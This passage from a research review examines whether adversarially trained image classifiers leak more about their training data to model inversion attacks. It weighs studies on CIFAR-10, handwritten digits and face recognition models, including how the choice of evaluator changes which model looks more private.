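Other researchers have since put these gradients to practical use. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports that a diffusion model produces better images when guided by a robust classifier than by a standard one. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses robust networks to find meaningful image changes that would alter a classifier's decision.

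### Recovering an image from its representation

A related demonstration starts from a network's internal description of one image. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, took the list of values $R(x)$ in the layer just before the output, which has far fewer entries than the image has pixels. They then changed an unrelated picture $x_1$ until its list matched that of a target picture $x_2$:

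$$\min_\delta \|R(x_1 + \delta) - R(x_2)\|_2 .$$

When the lists matched in a standard network, the picture still looked like the starting image, but in a robust network it had taken on the main visible features of the target. The match in the robust network also required a change much larger than the budget used in training, which suggests that adversarial training affects the network far beyond the small region around each training image. Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021), in *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, later trained a generator to perform the inversion, and it reconstructed images better from robust representations than from standard ones.

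This kind of inversion differs from a model inversion attack in what the attacker knows. Engstrom and colleagues gave the network the target image and inverted the resulting representation. Their method also worked for classes absent from the training data and for artificial patterns. These results show how much information a robust network preserves about whatever image it receives. Someone who intercepts the representation of a private photograph could exploit this, but the results do not imply that the weights alone reveal the training photographs.

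### From class features to private information

A recognizable class feature isn't necessarily private. For example, a robust classifier adds stripes to turn a horse into a zebra. In face recognition, a likeness can identify someone, but the gradient can only show what the classifier has learned. Santurkar and colleagues found that a robust model may rely on backgrounds instead of the object when the task is easy.

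Experiments by Torp and colleagues confirm that inversion depends largely on shared features. They trained a ResNet-152 on face photographs with randomly shuffled labels. The model memorized 99.6% of them, but the Plug & Play attack did not produce anything close to a likeness. Its embedding distance was 1.249, compared with 0.768 for true labels. This was expected, since each class mixed different people and had no common likeness to recover. In the reverse experiment, deleting more than 97% of the pixels in each training image did not significantly improve privacy. Neither memorization nor its absence determined the outcome, and the theory of recognizable gradients deals only with features of a class.

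An image prior also weakens the prediction. In the worked example, suppose the attacker's generator can change only the visible feature. Projecting the gradient through the generator then removes the weak features, so the best standard classifier, which has a weight of 2.94 on the visible feature, reveals that feature just as the robust classifier does. By this reasoning, adversarial training should help an attacker most when there is no prior. With a good prior, a standard model is safe only if it gives visible features hardly any weight, which is the aim of anti-adversarial training. But the example is very simple, and a real generator can also produce some faint patterns that mislead the search. As Smith and colleagues point out, the directions available to a generator differ from the signal manifold in Srinivas and colleagues' account, so a gradient could align well with one and poorly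 with the other.

These theorems cover linear classifiers, normally distributed classes and vanishingly small noise, and the evidence that their conclusions extend to deep networks is experimental. None of them covers an attack's success rate or the distance between a reconstruction and a real face. Together, they give good reason to expect a robust model to be easier to invert than an equally accurate standard one, at least at moderate levels of robustness. However, a robust model's lower accuracy is expected to reduce leakage, and the theory does not determine which effect is larger.

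## Side-by-side tests on small images

If robust models have recognizable gradients, an attacker who follows them without an image prior should get better pictures from a robust model than from a standard one. Mejia and colleagues tested this in 2019 by running three inversion attacks on standard and robust CIFAR-10 classifiers. In 2026, Smith and colleagues cited their paper for the claim that adversarial training makes inversion easier. The reconstructed pictures support that claim fairly well, but the measurements support it much less.

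### The target models

Two of the target models, a VGG16 and a wide ResNet, had ordinary training. Both are common network designs. The researchers trained the third, another wide ResNet of the same design, adversarially with a budget of 10 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. They say they generated the adversarial examples with the fast gradient sign method, but they ran it for ten steps of size 2, which makes it close to PGD.

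The two wide ResNets make the fairest comparison, although they differed in more than adversarial training. The standard one trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the training data, and the robust one for 200, with different learning rates. Both were less accurate than Mądry and colleagues' networks on the same dataset. The standard ResNet labeled 84.9% of the validation images correctly, about ten percentage points below its counterpart. The robust one labeled 78.5% correctly, about nine points below its counterpart, which had a slightly smaller budget.

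### Gradient ascent from a gray image

The simplest of the three attacks is the direct pixel search already described, which starts from a uniform gray image. Mejia and colleagues preferred gray to random noise because traces of the noise remained in the final image.

The attack on VGG16 produced sharp edges and lines with only a hint of the object. The standard ResNet's pictures were a little more recognizable but full of fractal and checkerboard patterns. The robust ResNet gave clearer pictures, each centered on a single animal or vehicle.

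When the target class was "bird", the standard ResNet assigned the image to that class after 3 steps of the search, and the robust one after 1,136. Mejia and colleagues conclude that a standard model has adversarial examples close to almost any starting image, so the search for a bird ends almost immediately. Random starting images gave a similar contrast.

However, the step counts don't measure leakage, and they probably exaggerate the difference between the models. The size of each step is proportional to the gradient, and adversarial training tends to shrink gradients, as it did in the linear case. An attack on a robust model would therefore need more steps even to cover the same distance.

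The final logits are more informative. The attack raised the bird logit to 150 on the standard ResNet and 44 on the robust one, while real training images averaged 11 and 7. Both reconstructions therefore scored far above typical training images, as expected from a search that raises a score without limit. Mejia and colleagues then showed the robust model's bird to the standard ResNet, which gave it a logit of 21, nearly twice the average for training images, so a second network, trained differently, also responded to the picture as a bird. This is the closest the study comes to an independent evaluation, but it covers only one picture, and the researchers give no figure for the reverse test.

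In another trial, Mejia and colleagues started the attack from a training photograph of a cat. The standard ResNet's gradient soon covered the picture with extra cats and destroyed its shapes. The robust model's gradient strengthened the cat's features and blurred the surroundings, including a person's foot and pants. They reason that an ideal inversion attack would leave a real training image unchanged, and the robust model came closer to that. But they did not try a cat photograph from outside the training set. The robust model might have treated it the same way, in which case the result would show only how the model responds to cats in general, not what it retained from training.

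### Searching at several scales

The second attack is adapted from DeepDream, a Google method for exaggerating the patterns a network detects in a picture. The attack shrinks the image, optimizes the small version, enlarges the result and optimizes again, so that broad shapes form before fine detail. Mejia and colleagues took ten gradient steps at each of four scales and ran the whole cycle five times. They also divided each gradient by its average size, which removes the advantage a model with large gradients has in the basic attack.

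This greatly improved the pictures from the standard models, especially VGG16. Adversarial patterns tend to consist of fine detail, and a tiny starting image has little room for them. The standard ResNet still tended to repeat parts, giving trucks several wheels and deer several sets of antlers. Mejia and colleagues suggest that the network's skip connections, which carry information past some of its layers, may be responsible. They cannot be the whole cause, because the robust ResNet has the same connections and did not repeat parts.

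The robust model's pictures did not improve much because there were few adversarial patterns to avoid, but the method made the attack more flexible. Starting from different random images, it produced nine different birds, including one that looked like an ostrich and one that looked like a hummingbird.

So part of the original difference came from the attack. Plain gradient ascent appeared to recover almost nothing from a standard model, but a search that favored rough shapes did recover them. This fits the view that standard models also contain recognizable features, obscured by stronger noise. Mejia and colleagues still judged the robust model's pictures better, but they judged by eye and give no separate scores for the multi-scale attack.

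### A generator trained against the target

The third attack used a generative adversarial network. Its generator was trained to produce pictures that the discriminator would classify as real and the target model would assign to a requested class. The real pictures came from CIFAR-10's validation set.

This attack failed against standard models. The generator learned to make pictures that resembled the validation images, then add a little noise to get the desired output from the target model. The pictures therefore revealed hardly anything about the target. Mejia and colleagues describe no corresponding result for the robust model, so this attack adds little to the comparison.

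A success would also have been hard to interpret. The validation set contains the same ten classes as the training set, and the discriminator learned their labels, so a convincing truck could have come from either set. Zhang and colleagues' image prior avoids this problem because it is built from other people's faces.

### What the pictures revealed

The images reconstructed from the robust model showed each class's typical colors and shapes, along with any background that most of its members share. Planes appeared against blue sky, boats on water, deer on grass and trucks on roads. Dogs appear in many settings in CIFAR-10, and the reconstructed dogs had only a contrasting color behind them. Logos on planes and advertisements on trucks came out as blurred lines. Mejia and colleagues conclude that only details that vary within a class stay private.

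They nevertheless describe the attack as reconstructing training images, which goes further than these observations support. The best evidence for this description is an image of a bird with a blue neck and a black body. The training images they identified as most similar to it all showed the same type of bird with the same coloring, whereas the closest matches for the standard models' images varied in species, pose and background. The image may therefore reflect a small group of similar photographs, which would be more specific than an average bird. But the authors say better measures are needed to tell whether an attack extracts a particular training sample or only the trends in a dataset.

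Two other studies of robust CIFAR-10 networks give reasons for caution. In one, Santurkar and colleagues generated images with much the same procedure and obtained an Inception Score of 7.5, compared with 11.2 for real CIFAR-10 pictures. They presented the images as new examples of each class, but the procedure doesn't show whether an image is new or copied from the training data.

Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, measured how much information a ResNet-18's weights hold about its training data. They estimated how much noise the weights can absorb before the classifier gets worse, since weights that tolerate a lot of noise store little that matters to its performance. Larger training budgets lowered this measure, even though robust networks are the ones whose internal representations can be turned back into pictures.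 A robust model may thus reveal more of its training set despite holding less information about it. Terzi and colleagues also found that their robust network associated the color green with frogs, another case of a shared background becoming part of the class.

Because CIFAR-10's classes are kinds of objects, the study can show at most that robust models reveal more about a class, not that they expose an individual person.

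### Distance to the nearest training image

Mejia and colleagues also tried to quantify the resemblance. They first passed the reconstruction and the training images through the target model and picked the training image whose vector of values in the last convolutional layer was closest in direction to the reconstruction's. They then computed the $\ell_2$ distance between the pixels of the two images.

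| | VGG16, standard | Wide ResNet, standard | Wide ResNet, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 99.2% | 95.7% | 99.7% |
| Validation accuracy | 82.2% | 84.9% | 78.5% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 17.0 | 10.8 | 21.2 |
| Mean similarity to the chosen image | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Mean pixel distance to the chosen image | 132.5 | 97.1 | 82.4 |

The robust model's reconstructions were 15% closer in pixel distance to a training image than the standard ResNet's. But the standard ResNet's were 27% closer than VGG16's, so network design mattered more than adversarial training.

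The first stage is a serious weakness because it chooses the training images for comparison using the target model's own features, which the attack has already pushed to extremes. VGG16's reconstructions had a similarity of 0.99 to the chosen images but also the largest pixel distance from them. Mejia and colleagues infer that VGG16 cannot distinguish between members of a class. If so, the chosen image is almost arbitrary, and a closer one could exist elsewhere in the training set. Choosing the images with the same separate network for all three models would have avoided the problem.

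Pixel distance is also lower for smooth pictures. Sharp lines and checkerboard patterns put a reconstruction far from every photograph, even if it shows the right object, so a soft, vague picture scores better. Some of the robust model's advantage may therefore come from its cleaner texture.

The size of the reported distances is also puzzling. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so on a 0-to-1 scale no two images can be more than about 55 apart. On the 0-to-255 scale, a distance of 82.4 would mean that pixel values differed by about 1.5 on average, which would make the reconstructions nearly perfect copies, and they plainly were not. The figures may be typical differences per pixel value on the larger scale. If so, a blank gray image would be roughly 64 from an average CIFAR-10 photograph, closer than the robust model's reconstructions. Mejia and colleagues report no such baseline.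 The ranking of the three models may still be meaningful, but the distances are not evidence that anyone recovered a training image.

### The plot of "privacy loss"

The paper's last piece of evidence is a plot of leakage against robustness. It measures robustness by adversarial radius, the distance PGD has to move an image before the model misclassifies it. The plot's four points are the three models in the table and a checkpoint of the robust ResNet after 10 epochs of training.

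The quantity plotted by Mejia and colleagues appears to be the pixel distance from the table, which they introduce just before the plot. A smaller distance means a closer reconstruction, so a falling line means more leakage as the adversarial radius grows, in agreement with the rest of the paper. They write that a larger radius "decreases the privacy loss", which taken literally means that robust models leak less, the opposite of the paper's title.

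Even with that reading, four points cannot establish a trend. Two are the same network at different stages of training, and a third has a different design. Only one model had completed adversarial training, with a single budget. The data therefore can't show whether leakage rises steadily with robustness or peaks at a moderate level, as Srinivas and colleagues' results on gradients would suggest.

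### Overfitting as a rival explanation

A model overfits when it does much better on its training images than on new ones. Such a model has learned peculiarities of the training set, which an attacker might be able to extract. The robust ResNet had the largest difference between training and validation accuracy, 21.2 percentage points, about twice that of the standard ResNet. It may have leaked more because it was overfitted, regardless of its gradients.

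Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) give the premises of this argument in *SoK*, a survey of how defenses against one kind of attack affect a model's exposure to others. They propose overfitting and memorization as the common causes of such side effects. They note that overfitting makes training records easier to reconstruct and that adversarial training increases overfitting. But they attribute the reconstruction of data from robust models to interpretable gradients.

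Overfitting is hard to avoid in this kind of test. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) describes an adversarially trained wide ResNet that fit the CIFAR-10 training set fully, even under attack, but did far worse on attacked test images. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) reports that error on attacked test images begins to rise soon after the first cut in the learning rate. Mejia and colleagues cut the learning rate after 100 epochs and trained for another 100, so their robust model probably went well past that point.

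The study's results don't fit a simple version of the overfitting account. VGG16 overfitted more than the standard ResNet, with a difference of 17.0 points versus 10.8, but its reconstructions were further from the training images and looked worse. This is only weak evidence against the account because the two networks have different designs. The robust ResNet's lower accuracy on new images should also have reduced leakage, so whatever made it easier to invert outweighed that effect.

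Face recognition models with ordinary training provide more direct evidence. Torp and colleagues trained models on shuffled labels, an extreme case of overfitting, and the attack recovered no likeness from them. Memorization alone therefore helps this kind of attacker very little.

Overfitting might still sharpen the features of a class that a model has properly learned. When Torp and colleagues stopped training a standard face model early, attack accuracy fell from 88.1% to 63.4%. But the model's accuracy on new photographs also fell, from 95.8% to 91.7%, so the drop in attack accuracy could just as easily be due to a weaker classifier as to less overfitting.

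A cleaner test would compare standard and robust models that have the same gap between training and validation accuracy. The network that Mejia and colleagues saved after 10 epochs could have helped, because it had little time to overfit, but they do not report its accuracy.

### A black-box test on handwritten digits

In *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) developed an attack that needs no gradients from the target model, then considered adversarial training as a possible defense against it.

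The attacker trains a second network, the inversion model, to redraw an image from the class scores the target gives it. The basic version, which Zhou and colleagues use as a baseline, minimizes the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and the redrawn image. They argue that this neglects small details that decide the class, and they improve the attack in two ways. First, they add a penalty when a redrawn image would be assigned to the wrong class. The attacker can't compute gradients through the target, so a "shadow" model, trained to imitate it, calculates the penalty. Second, they add adversarial examples to the inversion model's training data, together with the wrong scores that the target gives them. The inversion model learns from these examples which small changes affect the target's decision.

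In the digit experiments, Zhou and colleagues trained the target on the digits 0 to 4 and gave the attacker only the digits 5 to 9. They expected adversarial training to weaken the improved attack, which relies on finding adversarial examples, but they point out that it cannot stop the attack altogether. The changes that fool a robust model are larger and easier to see, but an attacker who only wants training data for an inversion model does not need to hide them.

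They tested two robust targets, with budgets of 0.02 and 0.3, and counted how many of the redrawn digits a standard classifier and an adversarially trained one labeled correctly.

| Training budget | Target's accuracy | Basic attack, standard classifier | Basic attack, robust classifier | Improved attack, standard classifier | Improved attack, robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 99.7% | 83.9% | 81.0% | 97.7% | 93.5% |
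| 0.3 | 99.7% | 93.2% | 94.5% | 98.1% | 99.6% |

The model with the larger budget leaked more on all four measures. The increase was clearest for the basic attack, at 9.3 percentage points with the standard classifier. The improved attack's scores had little room to rise. Both targets were equally accurate on unaltered digits, which avoids one complication in Mejia and colleagues' comparison. The robust classifier's scores deserve less weight because that classifier appears to be the target itself.

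The table has no standard model, but Zhou and colleagues plot one separately. Compared with that model, training with a small budget reduced the success of both attacks, while larger budgets could raise it. The reconstructed images followed the same pattern. At a budget of 0.02, reconstructed 1s looked like 7s, which suggests that the inversion model was relying on the attacker's own digits. At 0.3, a reconstructed 2 was closer to the original than the one obtained from the standard model. A developer who tested only a small budget would have missed this reversal and concluded that adversarial training protects privacy.

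Zhou and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes the target less sensitive to noise and reduces overfitting, so that a shadow model can imitate it more closely. Overfitting may have played the opposite role in Mejia and colleagues' study. The datasets may explain the difference. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* reports a small gap between training and test performance for robust models on handwritten digits, and a much larger one on CIFAR-10. But Zhou and colleagues' suggestion can't explain their whole result, because the basic attack, whose success rose the most, uses no shadow model.

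Another possibility is that a robust model's scores depend more on visible features of the image and so give the inversion model more information for reconstructing it. Zhou and colleagues did not test this, but it would resemble the finding that robust networks' internal representations are easier to turn back into pictures.

The two studies agree that robustness can increase leakage, but they measure different things. Mejia and colleagues' attacker has the model's weights and looks for a picture of a class, while Zhou and colleagues' attacker has the target's scores for a particular private image and tries to reconstruct that image. The second attack doesn't use the target's input gradients, so it doesn't test whether recognizable gradients make inversion easier. Handwritten digits are also an easy test for the attacker, since there were only five private classes and the members of each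 look much alike. The table covers only two budgets and gives no estimate of variation between runs, so it is unclear where the effect changes direction.

### Later replications

No one seems to have closely replicated Mejia and colleagues' experiment on small images with several robust models, matched training and an independent evaluator. Duddu and colleagues cite only two works for the finding that data is easier to reconstruct from robust models. *Amulet* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) presents a software library for checking whether a defense against one attack exposes a model to another. The library includes adversarial training, CIFAR-10 and a version of Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart's inversion attack, which are enough for a basic replication, but Waheed and colleagues' reported experiments pair adversarial training with attacks other than inversion.

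Later comparisons mostly use face recognition models and an image prior, where Smith and colleagues' first results seemed to contradict the 2019 finding.

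## Side-by-side tests on face recognition models

Smith and colleagues compared robust and standard face recognition models using an attack with an image prior. By the usual measure the robust models leaked less, the opposite of what the CIFAR-10 tests suggested. When an adversarially trained evaluator scored the same reconstructions, the robust models leaked far more.

### The models, the attack and the evaluators

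Smith and colleagues trained two common networks, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169, on FaceScrub and on CelebA. For each network and dataset, they compared a standard model with two robust ones trained against 10-step PGD. On FaceScrub, the training budgets were 0.01 for the moderate robust model and 0.031 for the strong one, on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. On CelebA they were 0.0025 and 0.01, so the strong CelebA model had the same budget as the moderate FaceScrub model. They kept the version of each network with the lowest validation loss, which limits the overfitting that complicated the CIFAR-10 comparison.

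Adversarial training made the networks much more robust to small perturbations. At a perturbation budget of 0.0025, the standard ResNet-152 for FaceScrub had a robust accuracy of 5.4% under AutoAttack, compared with 89.1% for the moderate robust model and 84.8% for the strong one. The strong model did slightly worse than the moderate one because it was less accurate to begin with. At 0.031, the budget used in its training, the strong model labeled only 12.8% of the images correctly.

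The researchers used the Plug & Play attack with a generator trained on FFHQ, a set of Flickr faces that includes nobody from the target datasets, FaceScrub and CelebA. For each model, they targeted 100 people and refined the candidate faces for 50 steps. Two Inception-v3 evaluators then scored the same saved images. The standard evaluator correctly labeled 96.9% of held-out FaceScrub photographs and 91.2% of held-out CelebA photographs. The robust evaluator, adversarially trained with a perturbation budget of 0.031, had accuracies of 93.3% and 83.4%, respectively.

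### Three measures, three orderings

These are the results for ResNet-152 with the attack's published settings. Higher attack accuracy means more leakage, as does a lower embedding distance.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy on new photographs | AttAcc@1, standard evaluator | AttAcc@1, robust evaluator | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, standard | 94.3% | 82.3% | 46.3% | 0.806 |
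| FaceScrub, moderate robust | 92.8% | 67.6% | 93.4% | 0.758 |
| FaceScrub, strong robust | 89.1% | 43.0% | 90.1% | 0.849 |
| CelebA, standard | 84.5% | 45.9% | 51.8% | 0.852 |
| CelebA, moderate robust | 81.8% | 41.5% | 71.3% | 0.822 |
| CelebA, strong robust | 74.8% | 26.6% | 73.4% | 0.887 |

Leakage falls as adversarial training gets stronger under the standard evaluator, but both robust models leak far more than the standard one under the robust evaluator. By embedding distance, the moderate robust model leaks most, followed by the standard model and then the strong robust model. DenseNet-169 gave the same three orderings on FaceScrub.

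Chance variation in training is too small to explain the gaps between the two evaluators, but it might explain the differences in embedding distance. Torp and colleagues also attacked a standard ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub and report distances of 0.768 and 0.781 in two comparisons. Smith and colleagues' standard model scored 0.806, so two standard models can differ by almost as much as the standard and moderate robust models do here. The ordering still deserves some weight because it recurred on both datasets and with both network designs.

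### Allowing for lost accuracy

The robust models were less accurate on new photographs, and less accurate classifiers usually leak less. Smith and colleagues did not train a standard model to match the robust models' accuracy, but the two standard models that Torp and colleagues stopped training early happen to have similar accuracy.

| FaceScrub model | Accuracy on new photographs | AttAcc@1, standard evaluator | Embedding distance |
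|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, moderate robust | 92.8% | 67.6% | 0.758 |
| ResNet-152, standard, stopped early | 91.7% | 63.4% | 0.852 |
| ResNet-152, strong robust | 89.1% | 43.0% | 0.849 |
| ResNet-18, standard, stopped early | 89.0% | 62.0% | 0.840 |

Attack accuracy was nearly the same for the moderate robust model and the early-stopped ResNet-152. The moderate robust model's lower accuracy could therefore explain why it seemed to leak less than the fully trained standard model. Its reconstructions were clearly closer to the real faces, measured by embedding distance, than those from the early-stopped model.

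Lost accuracy does not explain why the strong robust model scored 43.0%, because the early-stopped ResNet-18 was no more accurate and scored 62.0%. The two models' embedding distances were almost equal, so either the strong model's reconstructions were worse in a way that FaceNet did not detect, or the standard evaluator failed to recognize some good ones. This comparison is only a rough check because it combines two studies and two network designs.

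### A stronger attack

The published attack may also have performed poorly on some of these models. Researchers who test defenses against adversarial examples now expect adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to the defense or model under test. Smith and colleagues applied this idea to model inversion by changing the Plug & Play attack's loss and step size while keeping the generator and target models the same.

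They replaced the Poincaré loss with one of two alternatives. The first was ordinary cross-entropy. The second was cross-entropy with negative label smoothing, which sets the desired score for the attacked person slightly above one and the desired scores for everybody else slightly below zero. For both losses, the gradient with respect to the attacked person's logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_c} = p_c - 1 + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{C}\right),$$

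where $\alpha$ is 0 for ordinary cross-entropy and −0.05 for the smoothed version. The smoothed gradient levels off near −0.05 instead of vanishing, so the search keeps refining the face after the target model has become almost certain. With either loss, the researchers also made the initial step size ten times larger, which can carry the search out of a poor local minimum.

These changes are generic, and the researchers did not design them for adversarially trained models. The results below show, for each measure, the highest leakage that any of the three versions of the attack achieved.

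| Network, dataset and model | AttAcc@1, standard evaluator | AttAcc@1, robust evaluator | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, FaceScrub, standard | 96.9% | 76.4% | 0.712 |
| ResNet-152, FaceScrub, moderate robust | 84.2% | 97.0% | 0.758 |
| ResNet-152, FaceScrub, strong robust | 63.2% | 96.0% | 0.829 |
| ResNet-152, CelebA, standard | 69.5% | 66.2% | 0.838 |
| ResNet-152, CelebA, moderate robust | 56.9% | 71.3% | 0.822 |
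| ResNet-152, CelebA, strong robust | 36.4% | 73.4% | 0.887 |
| DenseNet-169, FaceScrub, standard | 97.8% | 83.3% | 0.703 |
| DenseNet-169, FaceScrub, moderate robust | 88.6% | 99.2% | 0.709 |
| DenseNet-169, FaceScrub, strong robust | 67.3% | 97.8% | 0.785 |

Under the standard evaluator, the stronger attack increased leakage for all the models but did not change their order. It therefore does not resolve the discrepancy between the evaluators' results.

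The robust evaluator does make the disagreement smaller. Under it, the standard ResNet-152's score on FaceScrub rose from 46.3% to 76.4%, while the robust models had little room to rise. The moderate robust model's lead shrank from 47 percentage points to 21 on FaceScrub, and from about 20 points to 5 on CelebA. Much of the study's most striking contrast, 46.3% against more than 90%, therefore came from an attack underperforming on the standard model.

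Measured by embedding distance, the standard ResNet-152 now leaks most on FaceScrub. With DenseNet-169, the standard and moderate robust models are practically tied. On CelebA, the moderate robust ResNet-152 still leaks most. The strong robust model leaks least in every comparison.

The measures sometimes moved in opposite directions. When Smith and colleagues attacked the moderate robust ResNet-152 for CelebA with the smoothed loss, its score rose from 41.5% to 56.9% under the standard evaluator. It fell from 71.3% to 67.1% under the robust evaluator, and the embedding distance worsened from 0.822 to 0.863. The attack may have added patterns that raised the standard evaluator's score without making the face a better likeness.

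The researchers also tried IF-GMI, an attack that adjusts the generator's intermediate layers as well as its input. With its published settings, it gave similar results for ResNet-152 on FaceScrub. The standard evaluator scored the standard, moderate robust and strong robust models at 97.6%, 89.9% and 67.7%, and the robust evaluator at 75.4%, 98.6% and 97.5%. The embedding distances for the standard and moderate robust models were close, at 0.724 and 0.730.

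### How an image prior narrows the gap

The image prior probably explains why standard models leaked so much more here than under direct pixel search in the CIFAR-10 tests. According to Peng and colleagues, the generator removes much of the noise from a standard model's gradient, and the remaining facial information is enough to guide the attack.

Robust models still have cleaner gradients during such an attack. Smith and colleagues displayed the gradients for two people as images, and those from the robust models traced the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face. But the generator already supplies a realistic face, so a cleaner gradient can help only by steering the search toward the right face. The evaluators disagree about whether it does.

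### Why the evaluators disagree

An evaluator recognizes people by the features it learned in training, which may overlap more with one target model's features than with another's. Ilyas and colleagues argue that separately trained standard classifiers tend to learn similar non-robust features because those features are present in the data. A standard evaluator may therefore give a reconstruction from a standard model a higher score because of faint patterns that both networks learned, even if a human viewer would not recognize the person. An evaluator trained to ignore such patterns would give a lower score, as the robust evaluator did for the standard models on FaceScrub.

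The robust evaluator may have the opposite bias. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) measured how often adversarial examples aimed at a chosen wrong label also fooled other networks. Examples from more robust source networks worked much better against adversarially trained networks. Robust networks thus seem to share features, some of which may mean nothing to people. High scores for a robust target under a robust evaluator could partly reflect these shared features.

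In support of that suspicion, the robust evaluator recognized 97.0% of the reconstructions from the moderate robust ResNet-152 on FaceScrub after the stronger attack, but only 93.3% of real photographs it had not seen. An attack that pushes a person's score as high as possible may exaggerate the features that the two networks share, much as a caricature does. The evaluator can easily classify such an image, but the image isn't necessarily a better likeness than a photograph.

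Shared features cannot fully explain these results. If they did, switching to the robust evaluator should have lowered standard models' scores on CelebA too, but with the published attack, ResNet-152 rose from 45.9% to 51.8% and DenseNet-169 from 50.3% to 68.1%. These scores rose even though the robust evaluator performs worse than the other evaluator on real CelebA photographs. It may cope better with the change from photographs to generated faces, but Smith and colleagues did not test this, and they treat neither evaluator as ground truth.

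### False positives and multimodal judges

Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) criticize the standard evaluator most forcefully in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*. They argue that many of the successes it counts are false positives, images that both the target model and the evaluator assign to a person they do not resemble. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that accepts images and text, as the judge. They showed it each reconstruction beside four real photographs of the targeted person and asked whether the images depicted the same individual.

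The two methods gave very different results. For the Plug & Play attack on a standard ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub, the success rate was 86.8% with the usual evaluator and 30.3% with Gemini. The usual evaluator accepted 90.9% of the images that Gemini accepted, but also 85.1% of those that Gemini rejected, so its verdict was almost useless for predicting Gemini's. For an attack whose image prior came from artworks, the success rate was 72.5% with the usual evaluator and 1.6% with Gemini. For dog breeds, where a match requires much less detail, the two methods were fairly close, at 82.0% and 74.6%.

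To check that the rejected images contained adversarial patterns, Ho and colleagues assigned identities at random to unrelated photographs as a control. The evaluator matched only 0.9% of these photographs to the assigned person, but it matched 89.0% of the rejected reconstructions from an attack on ResNet-18. This suggests that the attack had put something into the images that the evaluator recognized. However, photographs of lookalikes would have been a better control than photographs of random strangers, because a rejected reconstruction may have the right age, hair and face shape without being a convincing match.

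Gemini also makes mistakes. On real photographs, it accepted 93.8% of matching sets and 4.4% of mismatched ones. Ho and colleagues had four people rate each of 300 reconstructions and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed, which removed the hardest cases. Gemini accepted 95.2% of the images that people had accepted, but also 22.9% of those they had rejected. In another comparison with human judgments, the false-positive rate was 15.1% for Gemini and 43.7% for the usual evaluator. Gemini therefore matches human judgment better, though the usual evaluator performs less poorly when measured against people's judgments than against Gemini's.

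Other multimodal models may be much worse judges. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) asked open-source models whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The best model averaged 81.1% across six tests where guessing would score 50%, while a specialized face recognition network averaged 97.3%. The same multimodal model correctly judged 76.7% of pairs of white faces but only 60.4% of pairs of African faces. Dataset licenses kept the researchers from testing commercial models such as Gemini. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) also finds high error rates, and reports that the models do better when they can compare more pictures of each person. Giving the judge four reference photographs, as Ho and colleagues did, should therefore help.

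The choice of evaluator can change which of two target models looks more private. MaxViT, a network that combines convolution with attention, leaked about 12 percentage points less than ResNet-18 when scored by the usual evaluator, but about 2 points more when scored by Gemini. Ho and colleagues give good reason to think that the usual scores for standard models are inflated, but they did not include adversarially trained targets, so their results do not show whether a robust model's reconstructions would look more like the right person.

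### Which measure fits which harm

No single score covers all the ways a reconstruction can do harm. If the concern is whether a person could recognize the face, human judgments are the natural measure, and a multimodal judge is a cheap substitute. If the attacker would search for the face in a large photo collection, the relevant test is whether other recognition systems match the reconstruction to new photographs of the person. FaceNet distance comes closer to this test than attack accuracy does, but it still depends on the features of a single network. An attacker who wants to unlock an account needs to fool only the system that protects it, and an image that no human would recognize may be enough, so some of Ho and colleagues' false positives could still be dangerous.

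In *DiffMI*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether both machines and people could recognize reconstructed faces. Their attack reconstructs a face from a stored embedding instead of a class label. They used four recognition networks, including the one under attack, to compare each reconstruction with other photographs of the same person. When the target was FaceNet, FaceNet matched 98.6% of these pairs on one dataset, but the other three networks matched only 60% to 73%. The attacked network's score alone would have greatly overstated how well the reconstructions worked on other networks.

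Ten people also judged reconstructions from a network designed to resist inversion. In 71.5% of cases, they said the reconstruction and the target showed the same person. When they had to choose the right person from three candidates, they succeeded about 81% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The wrong candidates had embeddings fairly similar to the target's, which made the task harder. The 81% figure is easier to interpret, because the 71.5% may partly reflect a willingness to say yes.

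Side-by-side tests could settle much of the dispute over robust models. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026), a study of how people judge faces, found that artificial images on which models disagree are especially useful for learning which model matches human perception. Smith and colleagues' saved reconstructions include many such images. For the strong robust ResNet-152 on FaceScrub, at least 47% of the reconstructions from the published attack were identified as the target person by the robust evaluator but not by the standard one. For the standard model, at least 36% were identified as the target person only by the standard evaluator.

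Participants could try to match each image to the right person from a set of lookalikes, without knowing which model it came from. Mixing real photographs in with the reconstructions would show how well people can do the task. If participants recognized the faces that only the robust evaluator accepted, the usual score would be missing leakage from robust models. If they did not, the robust evaluator's high scores would reflect features that it shares with the target models but that people do not use.

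## Does robustness predict leakage across defenses?

Adversarial training is designed to raise a classifier's robustness, while many defenses against model inversion change it as a side effect. Torp and colleagues measured this side effect for one group of defenses and found that the models that leaked less were also easier to fool. Robust accuracy nearly determined the leakage score. Smith and colleagues then tested defenses and training methods outside that group. They found the same general pattern, but the size of the effect varied considerably between sets of models.

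### Three defenses that weaken robustness

The original analysis covers three defenses, all commonly said to work by making the model depend less on its training images:

- Mutual Information Defense (MID) adds a bottleneck layer and a penalty that limit how much the network's internal features reveal about the input image.
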